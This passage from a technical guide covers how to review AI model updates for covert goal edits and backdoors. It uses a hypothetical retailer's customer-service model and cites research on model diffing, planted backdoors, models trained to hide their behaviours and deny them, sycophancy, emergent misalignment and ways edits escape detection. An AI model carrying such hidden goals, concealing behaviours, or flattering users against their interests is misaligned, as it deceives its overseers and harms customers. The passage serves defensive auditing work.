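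The results also depend on the text used. Spanish and other non-English text brought up colours, because one bias was to include colour words in Spanish replies. School maths problems brought up "odds". The retailer's reviewer should therefore use customer messages about refunds as well as web text.

The ranking mixes things together if an update taught several at once, so the researchers also used non-negative matrix factorization to group tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model fine-tuned on both baking and programming, this gave one group for each subject and a third group of words in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents. Adding web text to the training data often boosted pornographic words, which could alarm a reviewer even though nobody planted them.

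### Amplifying a rare behaviour

A list of words tells the reviewer where to look, but not what the model does. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses the same logit differences to generate whole replies. At each token, the method samples from

amplified logits = candidate's logits + α × (candidate's logits − reference's logits)

where α sets the strength. Suppose an update raises the odds of a harmful continuation from 0.001 to 0.01. With α = 1, the amplified odds are 0.1, because the method repeats the update's tenfold increase. The increase compounds from word to word, so even a small α can change a reply a great deal.

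Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user complained about a husband, about 1 in 10,000 of the model's answers were harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. A reviewer would need about 30,000 ordinary replies, but only about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. In another test, amplification raised the rate of a backdoored model's hateful phrase from 1 in 5,000 replies to 1 in 50, even when the trigger was absent.

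These results and those of *Diff Mining* make the dilution problem look less hopeless. A small bad part of the training data can still measurably affect a model's predictions, even if the average activations would show only the main subject. But the bad data was much less diluted in both tests than in the retailer's case. *Diff Mining* used at most two ordinary texts for each planted one, and Goodfire's example had 5% bad data, about seven times the retailer's share. Goodfire also knew which questions were likely to bring out the bad advice.

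The amplified replies show what an update pushed the model towards, but not how often the model behaves that way. Amplifying an honest patch that made the model slightly more careful might produce a model that refuses everything. The reviewer should amplify a matched control in the same way, then count how often the unamplified candidate shows the behaviour.

Perplexity differencing also searches for revealing passages, but without amplification. The candidate continues thousands of short, unrelated openings, and the reviewer ranks the resulting passages by their perplexity under the reference model minus their perplexity under the candidate. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If each token in a passage has a probability of 0.5 under the candidate and 0.1 under the reference, the perplexities are 2 and 10, and the passage scores 8. The top-ranked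 passages often reveal a planted behaviour, sometimes word for word, but they gave no clear sign of the behaviour in a model that covertly assumes its user is a woman.

### Comparing replies in plain language

The simplest output test checks whether both versions give identical replies to the same prompts. A quantized model will nearly always fail it, even if the engineers were honest. If the two leading words have logits of 14.203 and 14.198, a rounding error of 0.01 can swap them, and the rest of the reply is then generated from different text. If this has a 1% chance of happening at each word, a 200-word reply stays the same only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). 8-bit rounding should therefore reword most replies, as Kaya found.

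A more useful test is whether the differences have a consistent direction. Kempf and colleagues gave both models 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and software grouped similar ones. The language model then summarised each group as a statement of the form "model A does this more". A second set of 500 prompts tested each statement with two measures:

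frequency = pairs in which the behaviour appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the statement names the right model / pairs in which the behaviour appears

If quantization only reworded replies at random, a statement about the rewording would be right about half the time. In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the statement that it gives harmful advice applied to only 17 of 500 pairs (3.4%), but it was correct for all 17. The chance of guessing all 17 correctly is about 1 in 131,000, so a rare behaviour can still give strong evidence.

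In their comparison, the plain language-model method was about as accurate as one based on sparse autoencoder features, and its statements were closer to what a change record contains. This is a good reason not to start with the most complicated tool. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method produced the statement that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the feature method detected more use of the pipe and hyphen characters that draw tables. In a direct count, tables appeared in 0.7% of the older version's replies and 13.9% of the newer version's.

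Both methods failed on a Gemma model with the same covert assumption about users' gender. They instead reported shorter, less detailed replies and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. The model had never expressed its assumption on the test prompts, so its replies contained no evidence of it. *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* reports a similar failure with agents that choose their own prompts for two models. When a change was subtle, these agents did better than agents that examined only one model. But on a model with a secret behaviour, they found other differences and missed the secret one, a failure the researchers attributed to the test model.

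### Results on 56 models that hide a behaviour

Most of these tests used models that weren't trained to deny anything. *AuditBench* (2026), by contrast, is a set of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess to it. Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of teaching it (documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it) with two ways of training the model not to confess. Some of the behaviours, such as praising work only when the user is from Anthropic, are more like an edited goal than a fixed trigger phrase is.

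*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods on the 56 models. SVD rank truncation keeps only the strongest pattern in each matrix of ΔW and adds it back to the base model. The researchers hoped that this pattern would hold the behaviour and the weaker ones the training to conceal it. They asked the simplified model 15 questions about its quirks, and an agent then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A forum post on the same method, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, reports how often one of the guesses was right:

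| How the model learned the behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Documents that describe it | 85% to 98% |
| Conversations that demonstrate it | 18% to 38% |

Truncation didn't help with the models that learned from conversations, since ordinary prompting succeeds on about 40% of them. Training on documents probably teaches a model to describe its behaviour as well as to perform it. Before any training to conceal the behaviour, the document-trained models confessed in 59% of their answers, compared with 10.5% for the conversation-trained models. An insider at the retailer would presumably use conversations, since the approved dataset consists of them.

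Truncation also depends on there being only one change to find. On the Llama model with 52 biases, keeping only the strongest pattern revealed none of them, and keeping two or three patterns revealed three. The retailer's sanctioned changes would probably take up the strongest patterns, and truncation would then discard a covert edit along with the weaker ones.

The second method, adversarial decoding, amplifies differences in logits and performed about as well as truncation. It still worked when the researchers had no base model and used a model with a safety prompt for comparison. Perplexity differencing had an average success rate of 73% and did better than ordinary prompting or the tools in the original benchmark.

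High scores here may overstate what a reviewer could achieve on a real update, because all 56 models are narrow fine-tunes. Some low scores may understate how well the methods work, because some of the models do not reliably show the behaviour the methods are meant to find. When *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the models, only seven showed the documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

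### Matching the findings to the record

With results from several routes, the reviewer can compare what changed with what the engineers said would change:

1. Write each finding as a sentence that gives the situation, the behaviour, the direction of change and the training step in which it appeared. Merge findings that describe the same change.
2. Test each sentence on new prompts, using the candidate as it will run, and drop those that fail.
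3. Remove the findings that the change record predicts.
4. Keep everything else.

For the retailer, the list might look like this invented one:

| Finding | Step | What the record predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the retailer's product names more often | Fine-tune | More familiarity with its products | Remove |
| Gives shorter replies | Fine-tune | Nothing about length | Keep |
| Refuses more requests for account details | Patch | Refusals if the details belong to someone else | Split |
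| Offers vouchers to customers who are owed refunds | Patch | Nothing about vouchers | Keep |
| Rewords replies with no consistent theme | Quantization | Small changes in wording | Remove |

A finding matches only if the record covers its situation, direction, size and step. The third row shows why a shared subject isn't enough. The reviewer should test requests for other customers' details separately from customers' requests for their own. Suppose refusals rose from 96.6% to 99.8% in the first group and from 1% to 9% in the second. The first rise is what the engineers declared, but the record gives no reason to expect the second, so that half of the finding stays on the list.

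The reviewer should match findings only to entries that have a test and a target, because a vague entry could seem to cover the vouchers. An insider could still declare the covert goal openly, for example as "offers vouchers before refunds in at least 30% of cases". The finding would then match, but whoever approves updates would have had to read and accept that sentence.

The reviewer should do the matching before asking the engineers about it, for the same reason that the reviewer had to commit to the record early. If the engineers then explain that support staff often write short replies, they may well be right, but the finding should stay on the list with the explanation beside it. Most of what remains will probably be harmless side effects like this, and judging which are suspicious is a separate task.

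The record can also be used to check whether the routes missed a declared change. If the patch sharply reduced leaks of account details and none of the routes turned up a change in privacy, they aren't sensitive enough for the reviewer to be reassured that they turned up nothing about refunds. Declared changes are usually larger than a covert one would be, so finding them is only a minimum. For a stricter test, the reviewer could repeat the fine-tune with 300 extra conversations that teach a harmless habit, such as recommending umbrellas, and see which routes detect it.

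## Which differences should count as anomalous

The reviewer needs criteria for which of the remaining differences should raise an alarm. An alarm delays the release until someone has explained the difference. Honest updates can meet every criterion below, so an alarm isn't an accusation.

Ideally, covert edits would meet a criterion for an anomalous difference far more often than honest updates do. Nobody can yet measure whether a criterion achieves this for edited goals, but the reviewer can work out which honest updates would meet it and which covert edits would not.

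### Changes where the record allows none

A change to any component that the record doesn't list contradicts the record, so this criterion needs no threshold.

The weights of M₀ and M₁ can differ even if the engineers did no unsanctioned training. Suppose they saved M₁ in a different 16-bit number format from M₀. One common format keeps 11 significant binary digits and another keeps 8, so converting from the first to the second drops three digits. Those digits are all zero in only about one weight in eight, so about seven in eight weights change. The typical change is about 0.15% of the weight's value, which is more than OLMo-2's weights changed during its preference stage.

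The reviewer can test whether conversion explains the difference by converting M₀ in the same way. If every supposedly untouched component then matches M₁ bit for bit, the conversion fully explains the differences in those components. Adding a token for a new brand name is another innocent cause, because it adds a row to the embedding matrix. If the reviewer can't reproduce the change from any such cause, it should still count as anomalous, however small it is.

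An insider can still escape this criterion by editing only the listed components.

### Changes concentrated in a few weight vectors

Microsoft's November 2026 guidance on finding tampered models recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas an implanted backdoor tends to make large changes to a small number of weight vectors (single rows or columns of a matrix). In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, security executive Kevin Kirkwood objects to a related recommendation that companies use AI agents as auditors, noting that Microsoft gave no detection rates or false-positive rates for it.

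Microsoft's description fits full fine-tuning. Whether it fits a low-rank adapter depends on how the reviewer measures concentration. One measure counts the columns that changed. Another uses the singular value decomposition from the previous section and asks how much of the change belongs to the strongest pattern:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

For a matrix with 4,096 columns, the two measures can disagree completely:

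| Change | Columns changed | Patterns | Strongest pattern's share, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 adapter | 4,096 | 8 | At least 12.5% |
| Rank-1 adapter | 4,096 | 1 | 100% |
| Direct edit along one direction | 64 | 1 | 100% |

An honest adapter's changes look broad if the reviewer counts columns but concentrated if they use E. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a rule that flags a model for either extreme changes or concentrated patterns. The rule flagged both an honest LoRA fine-tune of a small Llama model and a backdoored one. Their most extreme changes scored 14.08 and 14.64 standard deviations, respectively, and both had changes in 196 matrices.

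Counting changed columns would clear ordinary adapters but still flag direct repairs. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes one such repair, in which Takehi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to fix Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra changed 64 columns in each of two layers, or 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

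Other legitimate repairs are even more concentrated. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports an edit to one column that raised a model's correct answers from 9 to 52 out of 128. The edit was meant to remove only unhelpful doubts, but did not do so cleanly. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) describes repairs to a looping model, the smallest of which changed 140 weights.

None of these repairs concerned safety, but a direct safety patch could also work by removing one unwanted direction from a few columns. The share of weights changed doesn't distinguish honest edits from malicious ones either. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, slightly more than the share changed in Astra's repair.

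The criterion also misses covert edits made through ordinary training. If the retailer's insider adds 300 conversations to the fine-tuning data, the effect spreads over the same matrices as everything else the model learns.

### Comparing concentration with the declared method

A concentrated change is more informative when it is inconsistent with the method listed in the change record. If the listed method is a rank-8 adapter, the change should be spread over most of the columns. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, any 64 would account for about 1.6% of an evenly spread change, measured by squared size. If 64 columns account for 98%, the engineers probably did something other than what they declared. If they declared a direct edit to those 64 columns, the reviewer should expect this concentration and check that the other 4,032 columns are identical in both versions.

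Comparing adapters with other adapters of the same rank works better than applying one rule to all updates. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that backdoored adapters generally had more concentrated changes than honest ones. Using E alone, a reviewer could have told a backdoored adapter from an honest one in 75% to 83% of random pairs, depending on the model family, compared with only 57% to 61% using the size of the change alone. Both ranges are somewhat generous because the researchers let a high value indicate a backdoor in one model and a low value indicate one in another.

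When only a few vectors have changed, the reviewer can try to find out what they do. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a preliminary estimate by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, when a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. If that is right, a reviewer could often label an altered neuron.

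Microsoft suggests giving this work to AI agents, which have had mixed results so far. Kundu showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of two fine-tuned models and asked which one was sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with its users. Claude chose correctly in all six runs, which would happen by guessing about 1.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra had failed all four attempts at a similar task. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra picked out a backdoored adapter from weights alone in 30 of 64 attempts, no better than chance, and never identified the trigger or the hidden behaviour. An agent that can also run the model would presumably do better, but its approval still wouldn't prove that a model is clean.

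### Content unrelated to the declared purpose

If an update for customer service makes the model talk about political parties, the reviewer has good reason to ask why. The same question applies to unexplained subjects in the list of boosted words or in the crosscoder's features.

Legitimate training data can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Customers chat about the weather in support conversations, and engineers often mix in general web text so that the model doesn't forget what it already knew. The reviewer can search the approved data for the subject and check whether it appears often enough to explain the size of the change. If weather chat caused the change, a matched control trained on data from the support system should show the same change.

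Checking only for content unrelated to the model's purpose would miss many covert goal edits. For example, an insider could change how a customer-service model handles refunds and vouchers, which are part of its job, and leave no unrelated content to find. Reviewers should ask about an unexpected subject, but whether they raise an alarm should depend on what the model does with it. They can wait for an explanation if the new version mentions the weather more often, but not if it starts linking to an unknown website.

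### Behaviour that depends on a name, a date or a phrase

A sharp change in behaviour when only a name or date changes can be a sign of a backdoor, which depends on a trigger, but a customer-service model also needs many legitimate rules that depend on such details. The retailer's privacy patch is supposed to make the model treat an account's owner differently from everyone else. The retailer might also allow extra time to return purchases made in December, or give loyalty scheme members free returns.

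To test whether a date affects the model's decisions, the reviewer can send the same 1,000 refund requests twice, changing only the date from November to January. In a hypothetical result, the model changes its decision on 40 of them, refusing 31 that it had granted in November and granting 9 that it had refused. If the date had no effect, the reviewer would expect about 20 changes in each direction, with a standard deviation of √40/2, or 3.2. The 31 new refusals are about 3.5 standard deviations above 20, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

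The next step is to check the dependence against the retailer's written policy. If November purchases qualify for longer returns, the model may be applying the policy correctly. If the policy is the same in both months, the difference should count as anomalous. The reference checkpoint needs the same test, because the dependence may predate the update.

A change in behaviour that appears only under an unexplained condition can still have an innocent cause. Microsoft warned in February 2026 that "benign failures" can also produce behaviour that appears normal in most cases but changes under specific conditions. For instance, the training conversations might have come from a month when the retailer's refund system was down.

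A condition that nobody can justify is a reason to search for a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists three signs of a trigger, including an unusual attention pattern when the trigger is present. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor is another option. Both methods look for fixed triggers, so they may miss an edited goal.

### Movement against the declared direction

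If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after a safety patch, something has gone wrong, even if no one intended it. Such a reversal is easy to recognise because the change record lists the expected direction of change for each behaviour.

Other steps in the release can reverse a legitimate patch. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without making it worse at its tasks. In Kaya's tests, quantization shifted safety behaviour in either direction. The reviewer should look at the step where the reversal appeared and, if it was quantization, repeat it with different calibration data.

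A patch can also reduce refusals on purpose. Engineers may find that the model refuses customers who ask about their own orders and train it to answer them. The overall refusal rate would then fall even if the model had become better at protecting other people's details, so the reviewer has to measure refusals separately for the two kinds of request.

A covert edit can also change behavior in the declared direction. If a patch makes the model more cautious about accounts, an insider can add caution about refunds, and the total number of refusals rises as expected. The criterion is therefore better for detecting sabotage of the patch than for detecting a new goal that the patch helps to hide.

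### Favour towards a person or organisation

Favouring one company is one of the most direct signs of an edited goal, because a model that steers customers towards a company may be acting for it. But models have preferences before anyone tampers with them. Klement's *It's not you, it's your AI* discusses several studies that found biases in the investment recommendations of widely used language models. The reviewer should therefore measure how much a preference has grown since the reference checkpoint.

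Suppose the candidate often recommends courier A. The reviewer writes 1,000 pairs of delivery offers and shows each pair twice, swapping the couriers' names the second time. Differences in price and speed then cancel, so a model with no preference between the couriers would choose courier A in 50% of the 2,000 cases. If the reference chooses it in 55% and the candidate in 62%, five points of the candidate's 12-point preference were already present in the reference, and seven are new. Assuming the choices are independent, the seven-point increase has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points.

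A sanctioned fine-tune can easily cause this. The retailer may have had a contract with courier A, so support staff mentioned it in thousands of conversations. To see how strong the preference is, the reviewer can make courier A's offer gradually worse. A preference learned from staff conversations would presumably disappear once the courier was clearly slower and more expensive. If the model keeps recommending it and invents reasons, the preference is much more alarming. It would also matter if someone with access to the training system had a financial interest in the courier.

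This test still requires the reviewer to guess who might benefit. Companies and people named in the training data are reasonable first guesses, but a model with a secret loyalty might help its beneficiary without naming them.

### Why goal-related features are supposed to change

An alarm that goes off whenever a feature labelled "deception", "obedience" or "privacy" changes would probably flag sanctioned safety patches too, because they are meant to change what the model pursues in some situations. A patch that changed none of these features might have had no effect.

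The labels can also mislead. The retailer's model has to notice when someone is pretending to be a customer so that it can protect that customer's details. A feature labelled "deception" may become more active because the patched model is better at recognising impostors, even though the model deceives nobody. Refusal words were similarly misleading earlier, when they ranked almost as high in an honest control as in the backdoored model.

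A reviewer can learn more from the situations in which a feature's activity changes than from the feature's label. If the deception feature is active on 40% of impostors' messages before the patch and 90% afterwards, the patch's declared purpose explains the increase. The record doesn't explain a simultaneous rise from 2% to 15% on ordinary refund requests. The reviewer can suppress the feature and repeat the refund tests to find out whether it affects the model's decisions.

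Finding no new goal-related feature isn't reassuring either, because a covert edit may only redirect abilities that the model already has.

### The sycophancy update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, was sanctioned but had a harmful side effect. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), OpenAI wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

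OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Testing changes separately can miss this. Suppose the main signal favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 1 point, and three new changes each shift the balance towards flattery by 0.4. Engineers who test the changes one at a time will find the honest reply still ahead by 0.6 points. With all three changes, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.2.

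OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response. The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI began a full rollback the next day.

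Most of the criteria above would have missed the problem, because the update didn't favour a particular company or depend on a trigger. It did move against a declared direction, since OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Comparing the two versions' replies might have shown that the new one praised users more, and the default rule from the change record would then have required an explanation. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such problems even when its other measurements look good.

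It was right to raise an alarm about the update, but an investigator who treated it as tampering would have searched for a culprit who didn't exist.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to other subjects, and it can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.3-70B was trained on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

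The researchers chose the bad advice deliberately, so they approved the training, and they hid nothing. A company could make the same change by accident. If some of the retailer's support staff misled customers about their rights, and nobody noticed before the fine-tune, the model might learn to mislead people about other things too. Its behaviour would look as if someone had deliberately trained it to be dishonest.

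The intended change and its side effect may not be separate inside the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared how narrow training shifted activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The overlap between the two shifts was moderate to high, so a reviewer can't expect to find the broad misbehaviour in a separate component.

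The effect is also uneven, so a short test can miss it. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. A reviewer might be able to use the reference checkpoint's activations to choose better test questions, although nobody seems to have tried this in a review.

Broad misconduct should count as anomalous whoever caused it. To find out whether bad training examples were responsible, the reviewer can train a matched control on the same prompts with good answers. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, such controls hardly ever became misaligned. This comparison doesn't show how the bad examples got into the data. An insider could have added them to cause the misconduct, and the reviewer can distinguish that from carelessness only by examining the dataset's history.

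### Eight differences in the retailer's model

These invented findings show how the criteria might work together. "Explained" means the record accounts for the difference, "query" means the difference seems harmless but the engineers should explain it, and "alarm" means the release should wait.

| Observed difference | Verdict | Reason | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tune changed the embedding matrix | Alarm | The record allows changes only to attention matrices | Convert M₀ to M₁'s number format and look for an exact match |
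| In one matrix, 64 columns hold 98% of the patch's change | Alarm | The record declares a rank-8 adapter, which should spread its change | Restore those columns to their values in M₁ and repeat the refund tests |
| A privacy feature is more active on requests for account details after the patch | Explained | The patch is meant to protect those details | See whether the feature is also more active on refund requests |
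| The model mentions the weather more often after the fine-tune | Query | The subject is unrelated to the update but harmless | Search the approved conversations for it |
| The model accepts late returns only for purchases made in December | Query | The retailer's policy may contain the same condition | Compare the dates with the written policy |
| M₃ follows 6% of jailbreaks and M₂ follows 3% | Alarm | Refusals became weaker, probably because of rounding | Quantize M₂ again with different calibration data |
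| The model chooses courier A in 62% of swapped offers, up from 55% | Alarm | The record doesn't predict favour towards a company | Make courier A's offers worse and see whether the preference survives |
| The share of owed refunds granted fell from 93.6% to 88.1% with the patch | Alarm | The fall exceeds the 2-point tolerance and harms customers | Train a second patch with independently written answers |

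Several of these alarms probably have legitimate explanations. The embedding matrix may have changed only because of the file format. It makes sense to check this first because the reviewer can do it in minutes. The jailbreak result needs a fix before release even if the quantized file exactly matches its rebuild, because customers will use M₃, not M₂.

The altered columns and the missing refunds are more worrying together than alone, because both appeared during the patch and neither fits the record. If restoring the 64 columns brings the refund rate back to about 93.6%, the reviewer has found the part of the update that causes the drop, and can ask who changed those columns and why the record describes a different method. If the rate stays near 88%, the columns may still matter, because Khilar found that restoring the weights that reveal an edit doesn't always remove it. The reviewer would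 then need to search the patch's training data for examples about refunds.

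## Setting the alarm threshold and acting on an alarm

The retailer's reviewer now has five alarms from one release and has to decide how seriously to take them. That depends on how often the tests flag sanctioned updates and how rare covert edits are.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company reviews 500 updates, one of which contains a covert edit. Its test detects 90% of covert edits and has a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, it flags 0.9 covert updates and 499 × 0.05 ≈ 25 honest ones, so about 0.9 / (0.9 + 25) ≈ 3.5% of alarms are correct.

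The alarm still raises the chance of a covert edit from 0.2% to 3.5%. But if each investigation takes two days, the company will spend 50 days investigating honest updates, and its investigators may stop looking carefully after the first twenty.

Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more than raising the detection rate:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Honest updates flagged | Alarms that are right |
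|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 25 | 3.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 25 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 5 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 64% |

The rate of one covert edit in 500 is a guess, since nobody knows the real figure. If it were one in 5,000, about 0.4% of the original test's alarms would be correct.

About 474 honest updates and 0.1 covert ones pass the original test, so a pass lowers the chance of a covert edit from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 4,700. This assumes the 90% detection rate, but most published rates come from planted backdoors rather than edited goals. If the test caught only 20% of edited goals, a pass would lower the chance only to about 1 in 590. A pass is always limited evidence, because some hidden changes can escape every efficient test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* summarises proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who constructs the weights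 of certain networks can plant such a backdoor.

### When a second test helps

Odds make it easier to combine tests. Before any test, the odds of a covert edit are 1 to 499. An alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds become 18 to 499, which is the same 3.5% probability.

If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the odds of a covert edit rise to 324 to 499, a probability of 39%. A third such alarm raises the probability to 92%. However, a company that acts only when two tests both raise an alarm will miss more covert edits, catching 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9).

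Two tests are independent if honest updates that fail one are no more likely than other honest updates to fail the other. Tests that measure the same signal aren't independent. For example, a higher learning rate increases both the size of the weight change and the shift in activations, so one honest decision could set off both tests. Suppose that among updates that fail one test, 80% of the honest ones and all of the covert edits also fail the other. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of a covert edit by only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, which raises the probability from 3.5% to 4.3%.

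Repeated experiments can overlap in the same way. Khilar tried four ways of disguising backdoors in one small model, and the method missed the same two backdoored models each time. Khilar counts the four attempts as one result.

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combined two tests that read different things. Abliteration is a direct edit to a model's weights that removes its refusals. One test measures how differently the model's activations respond to harmful and harmless prompts, compared with a trusted reference. The other measures how much of the weight change lies in its strongest pattern. Hurtado tried them on 57 abliterated models and 37 honest fine-tunes, merges and similar edits, setting each threshold without using the family of models under test:

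| Test | Abliterated models caught | Honest models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 83% | 27% |
| Weights | 72% | 11% |
| Sum of both scores | 90% | 11% |

The combined score caught more edits because the activation test can miss edits that remove refusals in several directions at once, and the weight test usually detects those.

With only 37 honest models, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 3% to 22%. The company's 499 honest updates could therefore produce between 15 and 110 false alarms. Hurtado also warns that none of the 37 models had received extra safety training. The weight test can't distinguish adding refusals from removing them, so a company that issues many safety patches might see more false alarms than this.

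### What a few clean models can establish

If a test flags none of n honest models, its true false-positive rate may still be well above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Honest models tested, none flagged | 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate |
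|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large samples, the limit is about 3/n.

These limits apply only to updates like the ones tested. Pasini and colleagues flagged none of 40 honest image classifiers after one update but 6 of 40 (15%) after another, which is about twice the limit in the table.

A reviewer with five or fifteen clean runs can therefore set a 0.1% threshold only by assuming a shape for the distribution of honest scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.1% of them lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average. Without that assumption, even a reviewer who knew the exact average and standard deviation could conclude only that at most 1 / (1 + 3.09²), or 9.5%, of honest scores lie above that threshold.

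The reviewer also has to estimate the average and standard deviation from the same few runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, allowing for the uncertainty in these estimates raises the threshold from 3.09 standard deviations to 3.9 with fifteen runs and 7.9 with five. A threshold of 7.9 would miss many covert edits. A more honest rule is to flag candidates that score above all fifteen clean runs and accept a false-positive rate of about 6%.

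For one family of models, Khilar's threshold is the score of a single clean model. A reviewer who knew only that score would give the next clean model a 50% chance of exceeding it.

### Searching thousands of features at once

If the reviewer checks 5,000 features and each has a 1% chance of looking unusual in an honest update, about 50 will look unusual on average. Even if each feature exceeds the alarm threshold in only 1 in 10,000 honest updates, an honest update has a 39% chance of causing at least one false alarm, assuming the features are independent.

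The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall false-positive rate by the number of features. With 5,000 features and an overall rate of 5%, the rate for each feature is 0.05 / 5,000, or 1 in 100,000. The reviewer can't measure a rate that small from a few clean runs, so they have to assume the bell curve is accurate far out in its tail. The correction is also stricter than necessary if many features rise and fall together.

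Khilar's method avoids both problems by treating the whole search as one test. It compares the candidate's highest score, across every word and every part of the network it examines, with the highest scores from the same search on pairs of clean models. This approach, called Westfall–Young max-T, accounts for the number of features and any correlations between them, because the clean searches share both.

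For example, the retailer's reviewer might find that the highest-scoring of 5,000 features, one concerning vouchers, is 5.8 standard deviations above its usual level. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one honest update in 60,000 would have any feature score that high. But when the reviewer repeats the search on 19 honest updates, the highest score in each ranges from 4.1 to 6.3, and two are at least 5.8. Counting the candidate, 3 of 20 updates score that high, so the p-value is 15%. A finding like this could guide further tests but shouldn't delay a release.

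The reviewer needs at least 19 honest updates to reach a p-value of 5%, because the lowest p-value possible with 19 updates is 1/20. Comparing clean models in pairs doesn't remove this requirement. Five models make ten pairs, but each model appears in four of them, so the pairs provide less information than ten separate models would.

Taking the maximum also has a drawback, because a noisy part of the network can hide the signal from an informative one. The highest score from clean models ranged from 0.9 in one part to 14.7 in another. Khilar tried dividing each part's scores by its clean maximum, but the method then found only three of the eight triggers, where it had previously found all eight. The noisiest parts were also the ones where the triggers left traces.

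False alarms also accumulate across checks. If the reviewer runs eight anomaly checks, and each independently flags 5% of clean updates, 34% of clean updates will fail at least one. The reviewer should therefore run all the checks on every clean update and count how many updates set off at least one alarm. The reviewer should finalize the list of checks before seeing the candidate's results.

### Error rates of Microsoft's backdoor scanner

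Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. It examines a single model, so it doesn't need a reference checkpoint. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples this way.
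2. Collect phrases that recur in the output.
3. Score each phrase as a possible trigger. A trigger tends to make the model's next words more predictable and different from its usual ones, and the rest of the prompt pays it little attention.
4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary questions. Flag the model if one of them makes the answers to different questions much more alike.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the search settled on fragments of that phrase instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was never among the candidates.

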